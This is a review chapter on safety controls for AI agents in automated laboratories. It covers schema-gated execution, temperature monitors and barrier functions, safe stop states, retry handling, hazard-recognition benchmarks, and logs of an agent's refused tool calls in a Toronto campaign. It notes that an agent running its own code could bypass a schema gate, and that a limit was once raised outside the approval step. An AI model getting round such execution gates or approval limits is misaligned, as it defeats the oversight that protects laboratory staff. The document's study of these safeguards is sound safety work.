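In Strickland and colleagues' "schema-gated" design, the model can discuss anything with the researcher, but nothing runs unless the complete workflow passes validation against a schema. This works only if the gate is the sole route to execution. If the agent can also run its own code, it can bypass the schema, which then only describes the approved tools.

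*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) limits the model to turning the researcher's request into a structured statement of intent, from which ordinary deterministic code builds the workflow. This removes the errors a model might make while assembling the steps, but if the model misunderstands the request, the code will still build a well-formed workflow based on that misunderstanding.

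The main drawback of schema gating is that the system can run only the approved tools and workflows in its catalogue. Strickland and colleagues expect gaps in the catalogue to be most limiting in frontier research, where scientists need the most flexibility. They also note that a request can pass the schema check and still be scientifically inappropriate.

The researchers base their case for the design on interviews with 18 industrial experts, recruited through the customer network of Intellegens, a company with which most of the researchers are affiliated. They also reviewed 20 existing software systems and found only two that combined strict checks on every tool call with flexible conversation. Language models scored the systems, and their scores largely agreed, which shows that the scores are repeatable but not that they are right. The design is for computational work, and the researchers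 have not yet evaluated it in use.

### A temperature rule and its margin

While the heater is running, the software has to decide whether the mixture is staying within its limit. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind, about how measurements behave over time. If the whole run lasts 40 minutes, the rule for vessel 3 is

□[0, 40 min] (T < 80 °C)

The square means "always", the brackets give the period, and T is the temperature. Besides a yes or no, the logic gives a margin, which is the distance from the limit at the worst moment. Suppose the first three readings are 62, 71 and 78 °C, and the thermometer is accurate to within 3 °C either way:

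| Reading | Distance below the limit | Possible true temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 62 °C | 18 °C | 59 to 65 °C |
| 71 °C | 9 °C | 68 to 74 °C |
| 78 °C | 2 °C | 75 to 81 °C |

The margin is the smallest of the three distances, 2 °C. The result is inconclusive because the true temperature at the last reading could have been 81 °C. A program that ignored the thermometer's error would report that the rule has been met so far. With this thermometer, a reading has to be below 77 °C to show that the mixture was under the limit at that moment, and above 83 °C to show that it was over.

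Even accurate readings leave some doubt about whether a run is staying within a temperature limit, because the temperature could have peaked between readings and the run isn't over. A single definite violation is enough to show that the rule has been broken. Compliance can only be confirmed at the end of the period the rule covers, and only if the readings were frequent enough.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed an execution gate built around such a rule. It covers temperature, the force of the robot's grip or contact, and the robot's distance from protected glassware. Since degrees, newtons and millimetres can't be compared directly, the gate divides each margin by a fixed scale and takes the smallest result. With a temperature scale of 10 °C, a margin of 2 °C becomes 0.2.

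The gate intervenes if the result falls below a threshold, which the laboratory could set at 0.3 to allow for the thermometer's 3 °C error. The reading of 78 °C would then trigger the gate, so an inconclusive temperature in effect counts as a failure. Missing or outdated readings also trigger it. The gate runs separately from the AI model and keeps monitoring during long waits, when the agent may be idle.

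Such a gate will sometimes interrupt a safe experiment. Zhang and colleagues want laboratories to measure how often this happens, what share of hazardous actions the gate intercepts, how often the rules are broken anyway, and how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. They point out that an accident-free record means little unless someone has tested the gate with deliberate faults. To measure the gate's contribution, they would also run the system with the gate switched off, but only in simulation or in a risk-assessed set-up that connects real controllers to a simulated environment, with the physical interlocks still active.

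A control engine, adapters for connecting devices and a database that logs commands and events have been built so far. The gate and the fuller event records it would depend on are still proposals, and the hardware tests have not been done yet.

### Slowing down before the limit

Zhang and colleagues call their gate Safe-SDL, a name several of the same researchers had already used for a different framework in February 2026. The readings of 62, 71 and 78 °C show that the mixture is warming quickly, but the margin doesn't account for the rate of warming. If the software waits until 78 °C to switch off the heater, the hot metal may still heat the mixture past 80 °C. The February framework tries to prevent this by controlling how fast the mixture approaches the limit.

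*Safe-SDL* starts from an "operational design domain", a term from automated driving for the conditions under which a system may operate. It expresses each condition as a function of the laboratory's state and requires the function's value to be zero or less. For vessel 3, whose temperature T must not exceed 80, the condition is T − 80 ≤ 0. Other conditions could cover pressure, areas the robot must not enter, incompatible chemicals and the order of steps.

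A control barrier function then restricts the speed of approach. Let h = 80 − T be the distance to the limit. In a common version of the method, the permitted rate of warming is proportional to that distance:

dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)

where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 1.8 °C per minute at 62 °C, by 0.9 °C at 71 °C and by only 0.2 °C at 78 °C. The controller changes the agent's command as little as it can while keeping to this condition. If the agent asks for 1.5 °C per minute, the controller leaves the request alone at 62 °C and reduces it to 0.9 °C per minute at 71 °C. As long as the condition holds, a mixture that starts below 80 °C never reaches it. Starting from 62 °C, it would still be at least 0.9 °C short after half an hour.

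This guarantee depends on accurate measurements, a good model of the apparatus and enough control over it. Suppose the reaction warms the mixture by 2 °C per minute and full cooling can lower its temperature by only 1 °C per minute. Even with the heater off, the temperature then rises by 1 °C per minute. Above 70 °C, the condition permits only a slower rise, so no command can satisfy it. Changing γ wouldn't help, because the permitted rate always falls to zero at the limit. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the method assumes sufficient control over the apparatus, so a laboratory would have to establish that it has this control for each reaction before relying on the guarantee.

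The framework also tries to keep the plan consistent with what happens in the laboratory. It borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a change either goes through completely or leaves everything as it was. The steps, abbreviated CRUTD, are to create the request, read the sensors and lock the equipment, undergo a simulation, test the simulated result against the limits, and do the experiment. The software then confirms that the measured state matches the intended one before it releases the equipment.

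For vessel 3, the simulation could catch a problem that a range check misses, such as the heater overshooting to 83 °C on its way to an acceptable target of 75 °C. The confirmation step would show if the mixture never reached 75 °C.

The comparison with databases is limited because, as Zhang and colleagues note in the October paper, coordinating the software does not make a physical operation reversible.

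A more basic difficulty with simulation is that the software needs to know how much heat the reaction will release. Research laboratories often run reactions because nobody knows how they will behave. *Safe-SDL* suggests conservative assumptions until experiments have characterised a new reaction. This seems right, but it means the agent has the least freedom where the research is newest. The October gate relies less on prediction. A forecast temperature can inform the monitor but can't be used to certify that the run will stay safe.

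Engineers can use model checking to prove mathematically that a small piece of safety software follows its specification for every sequence of inputs in their model. *Safe-SDL* recommends concentrating the critical decisions in such a piece, because proofs for a whole laboratory's software would be impractical. The proof would not reveal that a chemist had set the temperature limit at 80 °C when it should have been 70 °C, or that the thermometer was in the wrong place.

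The most detailed example in *Safe-SDL* involves an agent that plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the agent proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives no measurements from the run. It reports no experiments of its own and leaves deployment results to a later version. Parts of the design exist elsewhere. According to *Safe-SDL*, UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories, checks resources and safety rules before a physical action and uses sensors to verify the result.

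### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping everything is the obvious response when a monitor detects a problem, and it suits the Toronto instrument, where a pause between injections mostly just delays the work. The instrument's emergency stop blocks new requests until a person releases it, but Liu and colleagues did not test the stop during the campaign.

Vessel 3 may be different, because an emergency stop that cuts all power also stops the cooling. Suppose the mixture is at 75 °C and the reaction would warm it by 2 °C per minute without cooling. The mixture would pass 80 °C in two and a half minutes, or sooner, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter. Losing the stirrer can also be dangerous, because hot spots may form, or unreacted liquids may separate into layers and react suddenly when someone restarts the stirrer.

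The laboratory therefore has to define a safe state for each process in advance. For vessel 3, this would probably mean switching off the heater and the reagent pump while cooling and stirring continue. Zhang and colleagues include a fallback in their description of each device, and for the sample heater it is to go to a safe temperature. But the heater's description cannot include an instruction to keep the stirrer running, so someone also has to define a fallback for the whole process.

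That fallback must work without the agent. If the cooling unit needed a new command every minute, an emergency stop that blocked all new commands would switch the unit off.

How much a safe state can achieve depends on what is already in the vessel. Suppose the complete reaction releases enough heat to warm the mixture by 40 °C. If all the reagent is in the vessel when the cooling fails at 75 °C, the temperature could rise to 115 °C. If the pump adds the reagent slowly enough that the vessel never holds more than a tenth of it unreacted, stopping the pump limits further warming to 4 °C, for a peak of 79 °C. In this case, slow addition protects the laboratory better than a faster monitor would. *Safe-SDL* gives the same reason for its drop-by-drop example. It also recommends designing the process so that the temperature stays within the material's limits even if cooling fails completely.

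Some processes happen too fast for anyone to intervene. Flash Joule heating, which passes a burst of electricity through a material, can heat it above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For high-pressure vessels, *Safe-SDL* describes rupture disks and relief valves, which release the pressure even if the entire control system has failed.

### When retrying is unsafe

Suppose the agent orders 5 millilitres of a reagent, the pump delivers it, and a network fault loses the confirmation. The software times out, treats the command as failed and sends it again. The vessel now contains 10 millilitres of the reagent, while the record may show one failed addition and one successful one. Repeating a command to set the target temperature to 75 °C would have been harmless, because the target would stay the same. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

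Zhang and colleagues propose giving each request an identifier that stays the same when the software retries it. The system can then recognise the retry as a copy and avoid running the pump again. The Toronto software takes a simpler approach and refuses a request for a well that is already in the queue.

An identifier doesn't cover every case. If the agent sees no confirmation and writes a new request for the same reagent, the new request gets a new identifier and the pump runs again. The software could also crash after the pump has moved but before it has saved the result. An identifier also doesn't help after a partial delivery, because repeating the full dose and skipping it both give the wrong mixture.

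Zhang and colleagues also want each device's description to mark irreversible operations, so that the software can forbid automatic retries or require a higher level of approval. A person approving a retry still needs to know how much reagent is in the vessel, which a balance under it could show.

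## Software tests of protocol errors and hazard recognition

Giving a model laboratory problems with known answers, without running any equipment, is the cheapest way to estimate how often an agent proposes something wrong and what share of its errors a check would catch. Some of these tests examine whether a model can turn a chemist's request into a correct protocol, and others whether it recognises a hazard.

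### Turning a request into a protocol

Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, tested software that turns a request in ordinary language into instructions for the Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that adds chemicals to vials, heats them and stirs them. The researchers, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wrote five requests and a reference protocol for each:

| Experiment | Task | Steps in the reference | Furthest stage reached |
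|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol | 6 | Physical run |
| 2 | Electrolyte solutions with three salts and varying amounts of a modifier | 11 | Physical run |
| 3 | Imine synthesis at three ammonia concentrations | 17 | Simulation |
| 4 | Ester synthesis, with diluted samples moved to a second plate | 21 | Simulation |
| 5 | Ester synthesis with six different reaction times | 15 | Simulation |

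In the simulation, the instrument's software processes the protocol but the robot's arms don't move. The robot physically completed two experiments, which involved mixing and, in one case, gentle heating, so it has not yet carried out any of the three syntheses.

The team compared 20 configurations of the software and ran each ten times. Some used a single agent, and others used a supervisor that delegated work to five specialised agents. They ran on GPT-4o (a 2024 language model), o3-mini (an early 2025 language model trained to reason in steps), or both. The configurations also differed in whether they had calculation tools and how they checked their own work. If the software asked for clarification, a script told it to use its best judgement.

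The main score for the steps is F1, which penalises both missing and extra steps. Suppose the reference has 17 steps and the software writes 18, of which 15 match. Then 83% of the software's steps are correct (its precision), and it has found 88% of the reference steps (its recall). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.86.

A separate score for the amounts is the root mean square difference between the written and reference amounts of every chemical in every vial, divided by the range of the reference amounts. A perfect protocol scores zero. Both scores evaluate only the protocol's commands.

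The researchers also compared the order of the steps but gave this less weight because several orders can be valid. In Experiment 3, the average correlation with the reference order rose from 0.61 to 0.93 when they changed the reference to an equally valid sequence, so the software's low score had come mostly from the choice of reference.

Using a reasoning model improved the accuracy of the amounts more than any other change. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini throughout reduced the error by 75% for single agents and 83% for groups of agents. The best configuration overall combined several agents, o3-mini, tools and a checklist for reviewing the protocol, and had an error of about 0.03. The same configuration with a single agent had the highest average F1, about 0.87. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and o3-mini, so these results describe the technology of early 2025.

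In Experiment 2, for example, the request specified a 1% solution of the modifier ethylene carbonate, but GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure compound. A 500-microlitre sample with 0.6% modifier needs 3 microlitres of ethylene carbonate, and therefore 300 microlitres of the solution. Dispensing only 3 microlitres of the solution would supply a hundredth of the intended amount. This command could pass a schema check, and a runtime temperature monitor wouldn't detect the error.

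Other errors came from gaps in the request. When the request didn't mention cooling the plate after heating, the software omitted that step about half the time. It rarely omitted the step in Experiment 4, where the request specified cooling to 25 °C. The software kept to the instrument's limits mainly by following instructions in its prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that such instructions cannot guarantee compliance.

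### What the self-checks fixed and broke

Panapitiya told R&D World, a trade publication, that language models tend to lose track of their original instructions as a conversation gets longer. This is one reason the team divided the work among several agents and added a review at the end.

The review is either guided or unguided. In a guided check, the model looks for one type of error at a time, such as inconsistent units, missing waiting times or the wrong plate size. In an unguided check, o3-mini receives the whole conversation and protocol, with instructions to correct any mistake. This check repeats until the model finds nothing more to fix, up to five times.

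Guided checks mainly improved the steps. Unguided checks mainly improved the amounts, whose error fell by 37% for the single agent using GPT-4o and by more than half in the other configurations. Unguided checks also lowered F1, because o3-mini tended to split one addition of water into several. The total amount of water could still be correct, so these extra steps mostly wasted time.

The researchers note that some of the improvement probably came from having a stronger model review GPT-4o's work. But o3-mini's reviews also improved protocols it had written itself, so a model can evidently catch some of its own errors. It can also repeat them. For example, o3-mini still split the water into separate additions, even though the prompt and the guided checks both included an instruction to add each chemical in as few steps as possible.

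Repeating the review catches few of the errors that stem from a misunderstanding. Suppose half of a model's errors are slips, and each review catches 80% of the remaining slips. The other half are misunderstandings that the model repeats in every review. One review would catch 40% of all errors, and five would catch just under 50%. To catch the rest, the laboratory needs a check that isn't based on the same misunderstanding, such as a separate calculation using the label on the bottle.

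Calculation tools are only partly independent of language models. In Experiment 3, the model gave a tool the name "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the tool returned the wrong concentration. Some of the tools get a chemical's density from a language model, so rerunning a calculation with the same tool could repeat a wrong density.

The researchers also gave the model procedures from three similar earlier experiments, with mixed results. In a configuration without tools or self-checks, the examples raised the average F1 by 0.044 and left the error in amounts about the same. In one with tools and guided checks, they lowered F1 by 0.024 and increased the error in amounts by 0.028. The examples helped most clearly with the settings in Experiment 5, perhaps because they showed how to write a protocol with timers.

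Help from people also had mixed effects. A systems engineer who corrected the software as it worked improved most of the scores but overlooked some errors, including a missing stirring command in Experiment 3. Three data scientists and software engineers only answered the software's questions. On the easier experiments, the resulting protocols were less accurate than those the software produced when told to use its own judgement.

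### Recognising hazards from a description

A protocol that matches its reference exactly can still be dangerous. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, tests whether models recognise hazards in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, a model has to list the hazards and predict the consequences of particular unsafe actions.

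GPT-4o drafted much of the material from safety manuals and textbooks, and human experts checked it. To grade the open-ended answers, o3-mini counted how many points in a reference answer each one covered. The researchers reviewed more than 200 of these judgements and found no errors.

The study tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with up to 86.55% correct, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at predicting consequences, with 85.85%. But no model scored above 70% at listing hazards. The models were better at naming common hazards (70% on average) than at noticing that someone was using equipment or chemicals improperly (53%). Noticing improper use seems particularly important for an agent that writes its own procedures.

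In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o repeatedly warned of fire but did not mention burns from hot containers or the health effects of breathing the vapour. A laboratory that followed its advice might prepare well for a fire but still have an injury from one of the hazards it omitted.

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored highest at listing hazards (67.85%), largely because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both beat it. The grading rewards each hazard found but doesn't penalise false alarms. An execution gate that refused requests over any possible hazard would score well but might stop most of the laboratory's work.

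Zhou and colleagues also tried adding relevant passages from safety documents to the prompt. Most models did worse, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, possibly because the extra text distracted them from details of the question. The method supplied only two short passages per question, so a better one might help. For now, a laboratory shouldn't assume that giving an agent the safety manual will make it safer.

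### Recognising hazards through a camera

A written scenario supplies facts that an agent in a laboratory would have to discover. *SayDo* (2026) tests models both in conversation and in control of robots. In one example, someone asks for a buffer solution from a run sheet, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine gas when mixed. A model that can describe this reaction may still cause it if it doesn't check the labels.

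*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise hazards in images from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The robot recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the tasks. They also listed unsafe factors, explained the hazards and wrote a plan. Depending on the hazard, the right response could be to proceed, check something first, stop and alert a person, or refuse.

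The results include several newer models. "Severe hazards" here are the cases that call for stopping or refusing:

| Tested | Multiple-choice accuracy | Overall safety score | Severe hazards underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
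| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5 | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

Of the models in the main results, o3 had the highest multiple-choice accuracy, but it underestimated nearly half of the severe hazards. GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score but underestimated severe hazards more often than Gemini 3 Pro. This can happen because the safety score averages ten measures, only one of which is accuracy on severe hazards. A laboratory choosing a model to decide when to stop a robot should therefore look first at performance on severe hazards, shown in the last column.

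Many of the errors seem to begin with visual perception. GPT-5.2's lists of unsafe factors overlapped with the reference lists by 36.8% on average, compared with 87.8% for the people's lists. Sun and colleagues found that models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. Sharper images and close-up views from the wrist cameras helped. Removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt made the models' answers considerably less safe.

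Grading was harder in this test than in LabSafety Bench because deciding whether a plan is safe is much harder than deciding whether a list mentions burns. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave its own plans an average of 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, so grading errors don't explain the whole gap. But the people's plans scored 88.4 and matched 85.4% of the time, so the judge was probably too lenient with the models.

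The models in this test did not operate the robot. *LabOSBench* (2026) comes somewhat closer to operating equipment by having agents use the controls of simulated instruments, including microscopes and spectrometers. It acknowledges that the simulators cannot fully reproduce hardware delays, calibration uncertainty or equipment failures.

### From a test score to a safe laboratory

A good average score can hide a dangerous error. Suppose an AutoLabs protocol specifies 100 amounts, with reference values between 0 and 1,000 microlitres, and the only mistake is that one vial gets 500 microlitres of acid instead of 50. The error score would be 0.045, not far from the best configuration's average of 0.03. A chemist would much prefer many small errors that produce the same score. F1 has a similar problem, because leaving out the step that cools a hot plate lowers it by about as much as including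 an unnecessary step that adds water.

Ruling out rare errors takes hundreds of faultless runs, and the AutoLabs team ran each configuration only ten times. Hundreds of runs would be slow and expensive on real equipment, but software can do them fairly cheaply and repeat them all whenever the model changes.

Software tests can also include hazards that nobody should create on purpose. It would be irresponsible to put bleach and hydrochloric acid in front of a robot to see whether it mixes them, but testers can give a model the same choice in text or simulation without endangering anyone.

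These are good reasons to run software tests before connecting an agent to equipment, especially since a bad result is often enough to rule out a particular use. If a model underestimates a third of the severe hazards in a set of photographs, a laboratory shouldn't rely on it as the only hazard reviewer. A good result is weaker evidence because the laboratory may have different glassware, poorer lighting or a worn syringe.

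### L3-Bench, a proposed test of complete experiments

Zhang and colleagues have specified a test called L3-Bench to find out what happens on the equipment itself. L3 refers to the third of their four levels of autonomy, at which a system adapts to measurements during an experiment. The tasks would include preparing dilutions across a plate and running a titration in which the software adjusts the flow in response to readings such as pH or colour. The researchers would also introduce faults, such as a displaced container, a slipping grip or a lost connection.

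The physical measures include the difference between the requested and delivered mass and the variation in volume between wells. Both are needed because a dispenser can consistently deliver the wrong amount. For heating, the test would record how far the temperature overshoots its target and how long it takes to settle.

The laboratory would time the system from the request to completion or a safe stop, with penalties for retries and human interventions. It has to set these penalties beforehand so that it can't later make the system look more autonomous by discounting the help it received. To assess reproducibility, the laboratory would repeat the experiment independently and check whether the results agree within limits also set in advance.

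The test would count safety violations both per operation and per complete run, because one violation in a 50-operation run is a rate of only 2% but may ruin the sample. It would also record how long each violation lasted, including during waiting periods, and whether the system recovered from the faults. Failed and abandoned runs would stay in the results, and laboratories would have to report the worst outcomes as well as the averages.

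L3-Bench has no results so far, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained the model they want to evaluate with it.

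## Evidence from AI-run campaigns on real equipment

L3-Bench would run agents on real equipment and count what goes wrong. Until a laboratory runs it, the closest evidence comes from research groups that connected AI software to instruments for their own work and published what happened. Each group gave the software a different part of the experiment, so their results are hard to compare without knowing which steps the software did and which steps people did.

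In Toronto, Liu and colleagues let an agent choose which finished reactions to measure. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Berkeley campaign in which agents designed battery materials and robots made them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) reports the results of a campaign in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic biology laboratory. In the fourth campaign, described in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), Walters, McDermott and colleagues used the A-Lab to heat every possible pair of 46 powders, with no agent choosing the experiments. Their records give the clearest figures on how often automated equipment loses a sample.

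| Campaign | Who chose the experiments | Who or what prepared the samples | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto dye screen | An agent proposed the recipes, chemists reviewed them, and the agent chose the order of measurement | People, with hand pipettes | 28 wells |
| Berkeley battery materials | Agents for 263 samples, people for 89 | Robots | 352 samples |
| GPT-5 protein synthesis | GPT-5 | Robots in a cloud laboratory | More than 36,000 reactions |
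| Berkeley pairwise heating | People, in advance | Robots | 1,035 samples |

### The Toronto campaign

People did all the chemistry in Toronto. They pipetted the p-toluidine, oxidants and water into the wells by hand, shook the sealed plate for 16 hours and added sodium thiosulfate to stop the reactions. They then added acetanilide as an internal standard, filtered each well by hand into a fresh plate and put that plate in the instrument. The agent started choosing what to measure only after these steps.

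The researcher used a switch to let the agent submit single injections and gave a one-time approval for the whole campaign. The agent submitted 11 injections before the approval and 20 afterwards, and there was one injection of pure solvent during method development. Twelve of the 32 injections therefore fell outside the campaign and did not count toward its limit. This did no harm on a plate with enough liquid for repeats, but a laboratory with a scarce sample would need a limit that counts injections from every route to the instrument.

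The approved limit was 20 injections. About 20 minutes after approving it, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30, bypassing the approval step. The person in charge made this decision, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections anyway. But if someone else had edited the campaign record in the same way, the agent would have had a higher limit that nobody had approved.

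In its longest stretch without a message from the researcher, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as possible failed transfers, and the chemists agreed. The internal standard was missing from both. The agent also injected one of the two at least twice during the campaign without getting a usable result, so the fault was probably in the well rather than the injection. If so, these two samples were lost in a manual step.

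One of the two lost wells contained the highest dose of Oxone, a commercial oxidant, so the team's figure for the best Oxone recipe comes from only three of the four doses.

### What the software refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main chat room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests | What the refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 | An injection without permission |
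| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for the instrument |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | A runaway loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the injection limit twice on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 runs in the queue |

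Software on the laboratory's server stopped nine of these requests, and the instrument's own computer stopped the other three.

The software refused 12 of the agent's 465 calls, or 2.6%. However, most of the 465 calls did things like reading records and analysing data, which can't use up a sample. Ten of the refusals came when the agent was trying to submit a well. It did submit 31 injections, so the software refused roughly a quarter of its attempts, which is a better guide to how often the agent needed the checks.

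Only one of the 12 refusals was about permission. The agent tried to submit an injection while its switch was off, was refused, and then posted the request in the chat room for the researcher to review. The other 11 were about duplicates and a busy instrument. They were also useful, because a loop of resubmissions could empty a well.

But the list contains no request for an unapproved method, a forbidden well or an injection over the limit, so the campaign doesn't show whether the software would have stopped such a request from reaching the instrument. To find out, the team would have to send forbidden requests on purpose.

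All 12 refusals in the log came in the first 52 minutes, when the researcher was still approving the campaign and adjusting its limits. At least one more came after the team had exported the log. The researcher had asked the agent to retry the two failed wells, and the software rejected the first because someone was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's program. The log contains no further injection of the second well.

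Liu and colleagues left two controls untested, the emergency stop and a button that cancels the agent's current action. By design, neither interrupts an injection that is already running. They have also not yet tested a campaign that pauses itself when a specific problem occurs and waits for a person to decide whether to continue.

The software checks didn't cover chemical hazards, so the chemists who reviewed the recipes had to judge the danger of mixing strong oxidants with organic compounds. Each well held only 0.2 millilitres, so a mistake would probably have done little harm. The same arrangement would be much riskier in a laboratory where the agent could order a litre.

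### How people confirmed the dye result

Potassium permanganate at four equivalents produced the most dye, about 30% of the theoretical maximum. The best wells from the next three oxidant systems produced only 6.8% to 8.2% as much dye as permanganate did. Measurement uncertainty was about 13%, so the team could not reliably rank those three.

Three organic chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the data. The team then made a sample of the dye by a known method, using manganese dioxide, and ran it through the instrument, where it behaved the same way as the compound in the wells. This match strongly confirms the dye's identity because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

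The team also checked the amounts in two ways. During the campaign, the agent had compared wells by their mass-spectrometry signals. Afterwards, the team measured the amounts by light absorption, using the synthesised dye to calibrate the instrument's detector. They also recalculated the absorption results with the manufacturer's software. In both checks, permanganate was far ahead and the same well came out best.

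However, the checks on the amounts used data from the same wells, so they would not reveal a mistake in filling one. The permanganate results show why this matters:

| Permanganate (equivalents) | Dye, agent's analysis | Dye, manufacturer's software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 34 |
| 1 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |

The figures are percentages of the best well. Two equivalents gave about a third as much dye as one equivalent, yet four equivalents gave the most, which is odd. The cause may be chemical, or someone may have made a pipetting error. Two analyses of the same measurement will agree in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right. The internal standard can't either, because people added it after the reaction had finished. The simplest check would be to prepare the two-equivalent well again, but the team made only one well for each condition.

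The evidence that permanganate outperformed the other oxidants is much stronger than the evidence that four equivalents is the best amount. All four permanganate wells produced at least three times as much dye as the best well of any other oxidant, so a single pipetting error couldn't explain permanganate's lead. The conclusion about the best amount depends on a single well.

### Replaying the same plate

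Because the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign could not show whether the agent was good at deciding which wells to skip. Liu and colleagues tested this separately by replacing the instrument with a simulator. When the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, chose a well, the simulator returned the stored measurement from the real plate.

The team planned three simulated campaigns at each of nine injection limits. They stopped after one campaign at two of the larger limits to save money, which left 23 in total. A campaign succeeded if the agent identified the best well on the plate:

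| Injection limit | Successful campaigns | Chance that a random choice includes the best well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent clearly did better than chance at the lower limits. With eight injections, random selection would succeed all three times only about 2% of the time. The results at the highest limits are much less informative. With 24 injections, random selection would succeed all three times about 63% of the time, and with 28 it would always succeed.

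Random selection is also a weak baseline, because no chemist would choose wells that way. A simple rule, starting with the highest dose of each oxidant, would have found the best well on this plate within six injections, while the agent typically needed about seven. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since it is easy to think of a good rule after seeing the results. But it shows that beating random selection doesn't establish that a language model is worth using here. Liu and colleagues say a fair test would include fixed schedules, simple rules and Bayesian optimisation, which they leave for future work.

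When the limit was high enough to measure the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until its 21st injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. This happened in a single campaign, so it may not be typical. Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers set the limit deliberately and tell the agent whether they want a quick answer or a complete survey.

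The replay was easier than a real campaign in some respects. The simulator had one stored file for each well, so the agent couldn't learn anything new from a repeat injection, and no sample could run out. The instructions also gave the agent a numerical threshold for recognising a failed injection, so the test doesn't show whether the agent could have recognised an invalid measurement on its own.

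With 12 or more injections, the agent reproduced the complete ranking of the six oxidant systems every time, including the order of the three that the absorption measurements couldn't separate. This shows that the agent read the stored data consistently, but the order of those three might change on a newly prepared plate.

### GPT-5 and protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells, using a mixture of chemicals and machinery extracted from cells. The campaign with Ginkgo aimed to make this cheaper. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 different reactions over six rounds. Robots carried out the reactions in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, which users operate remotely through software.

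*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% reduction in cost per gram compared with the previous best, and 27% more protein per litre. According to the paper, GPT-5 and the laboratory together designed and ran the experiments, analysed the data and formed new hypotheses.

R&D World says the campaign lasted six months "with minimal human intervention". Without a count of interventions, that could mean that someone occasionally refilled a bottle or that technicians regularly rescued failed plates. The Toronto log is more useful here, even though the campaign was tiny, because it records when the researcher stepped in and what the software refused. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* (2026) calls the results measurable but the limitations significant.

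According to the preprint's abstract, software checked GPT-5's designs against a schema to make sure they were properly specified before they reached the robots. As with the heater, a design can pass this check and still be a poor experiment.

The cost per gram depends directly on the measured protein yield of each reaction. R&D World gives the final cost as $422 per gram of a green fluorescent protein used as a standard test. A 40% reduction implies that the previous best was about $700. If the laboratory's protein readings were 10% too high, the true cost would be about $464 per gram, and the saving would be 34% instead of 40%, assuming the earlier figure was accurate. A calibration error could therefore change the reported saving even if every robot worked perfectly.

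The best reading in a search this large also tends to be an overestimate. As an invented example, suppose 36,000 recipes were all equally good and each measurement had a random error of 5%. The highest reading would be about 21% above the true value by chance alone. The solution is to make the winning recipe again several times and estimate the gain from only the new measurements. For this kind of result, the number of repeats matters more than the total number of reactions.

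When Ginkgo Bioworks announced the results, it noted that the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed. It also began selling the improved reaction mixture, so other laboratories can check how much protein it makes. The cost is harder to check because it also depends on ingredient prices and how much of each ingredient the recipe uses.

### Battery materials in a glovebox

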